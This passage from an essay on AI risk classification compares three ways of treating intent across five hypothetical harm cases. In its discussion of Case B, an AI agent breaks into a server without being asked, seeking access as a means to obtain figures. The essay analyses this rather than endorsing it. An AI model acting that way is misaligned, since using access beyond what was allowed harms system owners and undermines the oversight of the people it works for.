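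3. A provider that records whether somebody wants the harm is more likely to choose measures that work.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate misuse from misalignment and mistakes for this reason. One objection is that the most serious cases combine these causes. Suppose a criminal discovers the faulty routine in Case C before it fails, and uses it to extort money from hospitals. The harm then depends on an unintended flaw, programmers who did not check the code, and a criminal who deliberately exploited it.

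The objection holds against a single label but not against a record with several entries. The provider could correct the model, the programmers could review the code and the police could look for the criminal, and each of these steps might prevent the harm. Someone who had to choose between "accident" and "attack" would probably neglect at least one of these steps.

Some measures limit harm whatever its cause, as containment buildings do at nuclear plants. Brown and Cox favour investing in resilience, the ability of systems to keep working after a disruption or recover quickly, because it reduces the damage from attacks, accidents and natural disasters alike. For example, a hospital that can return to paper records can keep working whatever made its software fail. However, somebody has to pay for resilience. Brown and Cox criticise the terrorism insurance that the United States introduced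 after 2001 because it protected infrastructure owners from losses and so gave them less reason to strengthen their systems. A broad liability shield for AI providers could have a similar effect.

### Three designs on the five cases

A taxonomy can use intent for its top-level division, record it separately for each party, or leave it out. The designs give different results on the five cases:

| Case | Top-level division | Recorded for each party | Left out |
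|---|---|---|---|
| A. Directed attack | Intentional | Cyberattack; user intended the harm, provider knew of the risk | Cyberattack |
| B. Unasked break-in | Unintentional if only people count; disputed if the agent counts | Cyberattack; no person intended it, agent sought access as a means | Cyberattack |
| C. Shared flaw | Unintentional | Infrastructure failure; nobody intended it, provider's knowledge to be established | Infrastructure failure |
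| D. Fraud model | Intentional | Fraud; provider intended the harm | Fraud |
| E. Same rejections everywhere | Disputed | Exclusion from work; employers intended their own rejections only | Exclusion from work |

None of the three designs is enough by itself to determine whether a case is systemic. Under all three, Case D is too small and its model too weak to count as systemic.

A top-level division by intent helps regulators because it matches existing institutions. Police and intelligence services know about attackers, while product safety inspectors know about faults. But someone has to assign each risk to a side before anyone assesses it, and Cases B and E could fit both sides or neither. The division also has no good place for people who knowingly run a risk, which was Krueger's objection to dividing risks into accidents and misuse. If the duties on one side are stricter, providers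 will argue that their risks belong on the other.

Leaving intent out gives a regulator the simplest rules, and they are hard to evade. Such rules are enough for deciding which models to supervise, but to judge whether a provider's safeguards are strong enough, the regulator also needs to know whether they must withstand ten mistakes or 500 deliberate attempts. Recording intent for each party provides that information without splitting the list. However, it also makes forms longer and lawyers more cautious, since a company may not want to write down what its staff knew if a victim could later use the record in court.

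A provider has to assess most risks before anything has happened, so it cannot record what a particular user intended, but it can record its assumptions about who might try to cause harm, how skilled they are and how often they could try. If it first divides risks by intent, it can assign hostile users to one team and faults to another, but it may be tempted to blame its customers for every problem. If it leaves intent out, it avoids guessing people's motives and saves some work, but it may test a safeguard with ten attempts when it should have used 500.

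Incident databases often record events before anyone knows the full story. If intent is a top-level division, an editor has to classify a case as intentional or unintentional on the first day and may have to move it when investigators publish their findings. If the database leaves intent out, its categories stay stable, but it cannot show, for example, whether deliberate fraud is growing faster than accidental harm. If it records each party's intent separately, the editor can write "unknown" and update the entry later. Separate entries also suit laws such as the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act, which has different tests of mental state for operators and developers.

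Pooled records can also mislead. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attacks of type A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 per cent, so a defender would want to strengthen the defences against type A. But highly trained attackers had mostly chosen type A. Within each group, type B worked better. Trained attackers succeeded 91 per cent of the time with type B and 50 per cent with type A, and the others succeeded 10 per cent of the time with type B and 5 per cent with type A. Everyone in the example intends harm, so recording only intent would not prevent the defender's mistake, and the database would also need to include the attackers' skill.

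Separate entries require more judgements, so they take longer to complete and people will disagree about them more often. They also depend on evidence that companies may not keep. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* describes a proposal that would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights and activity logs. With these records, investigators could rerun the model in Case B and check whether it still breaks into the server when it already has the figures.
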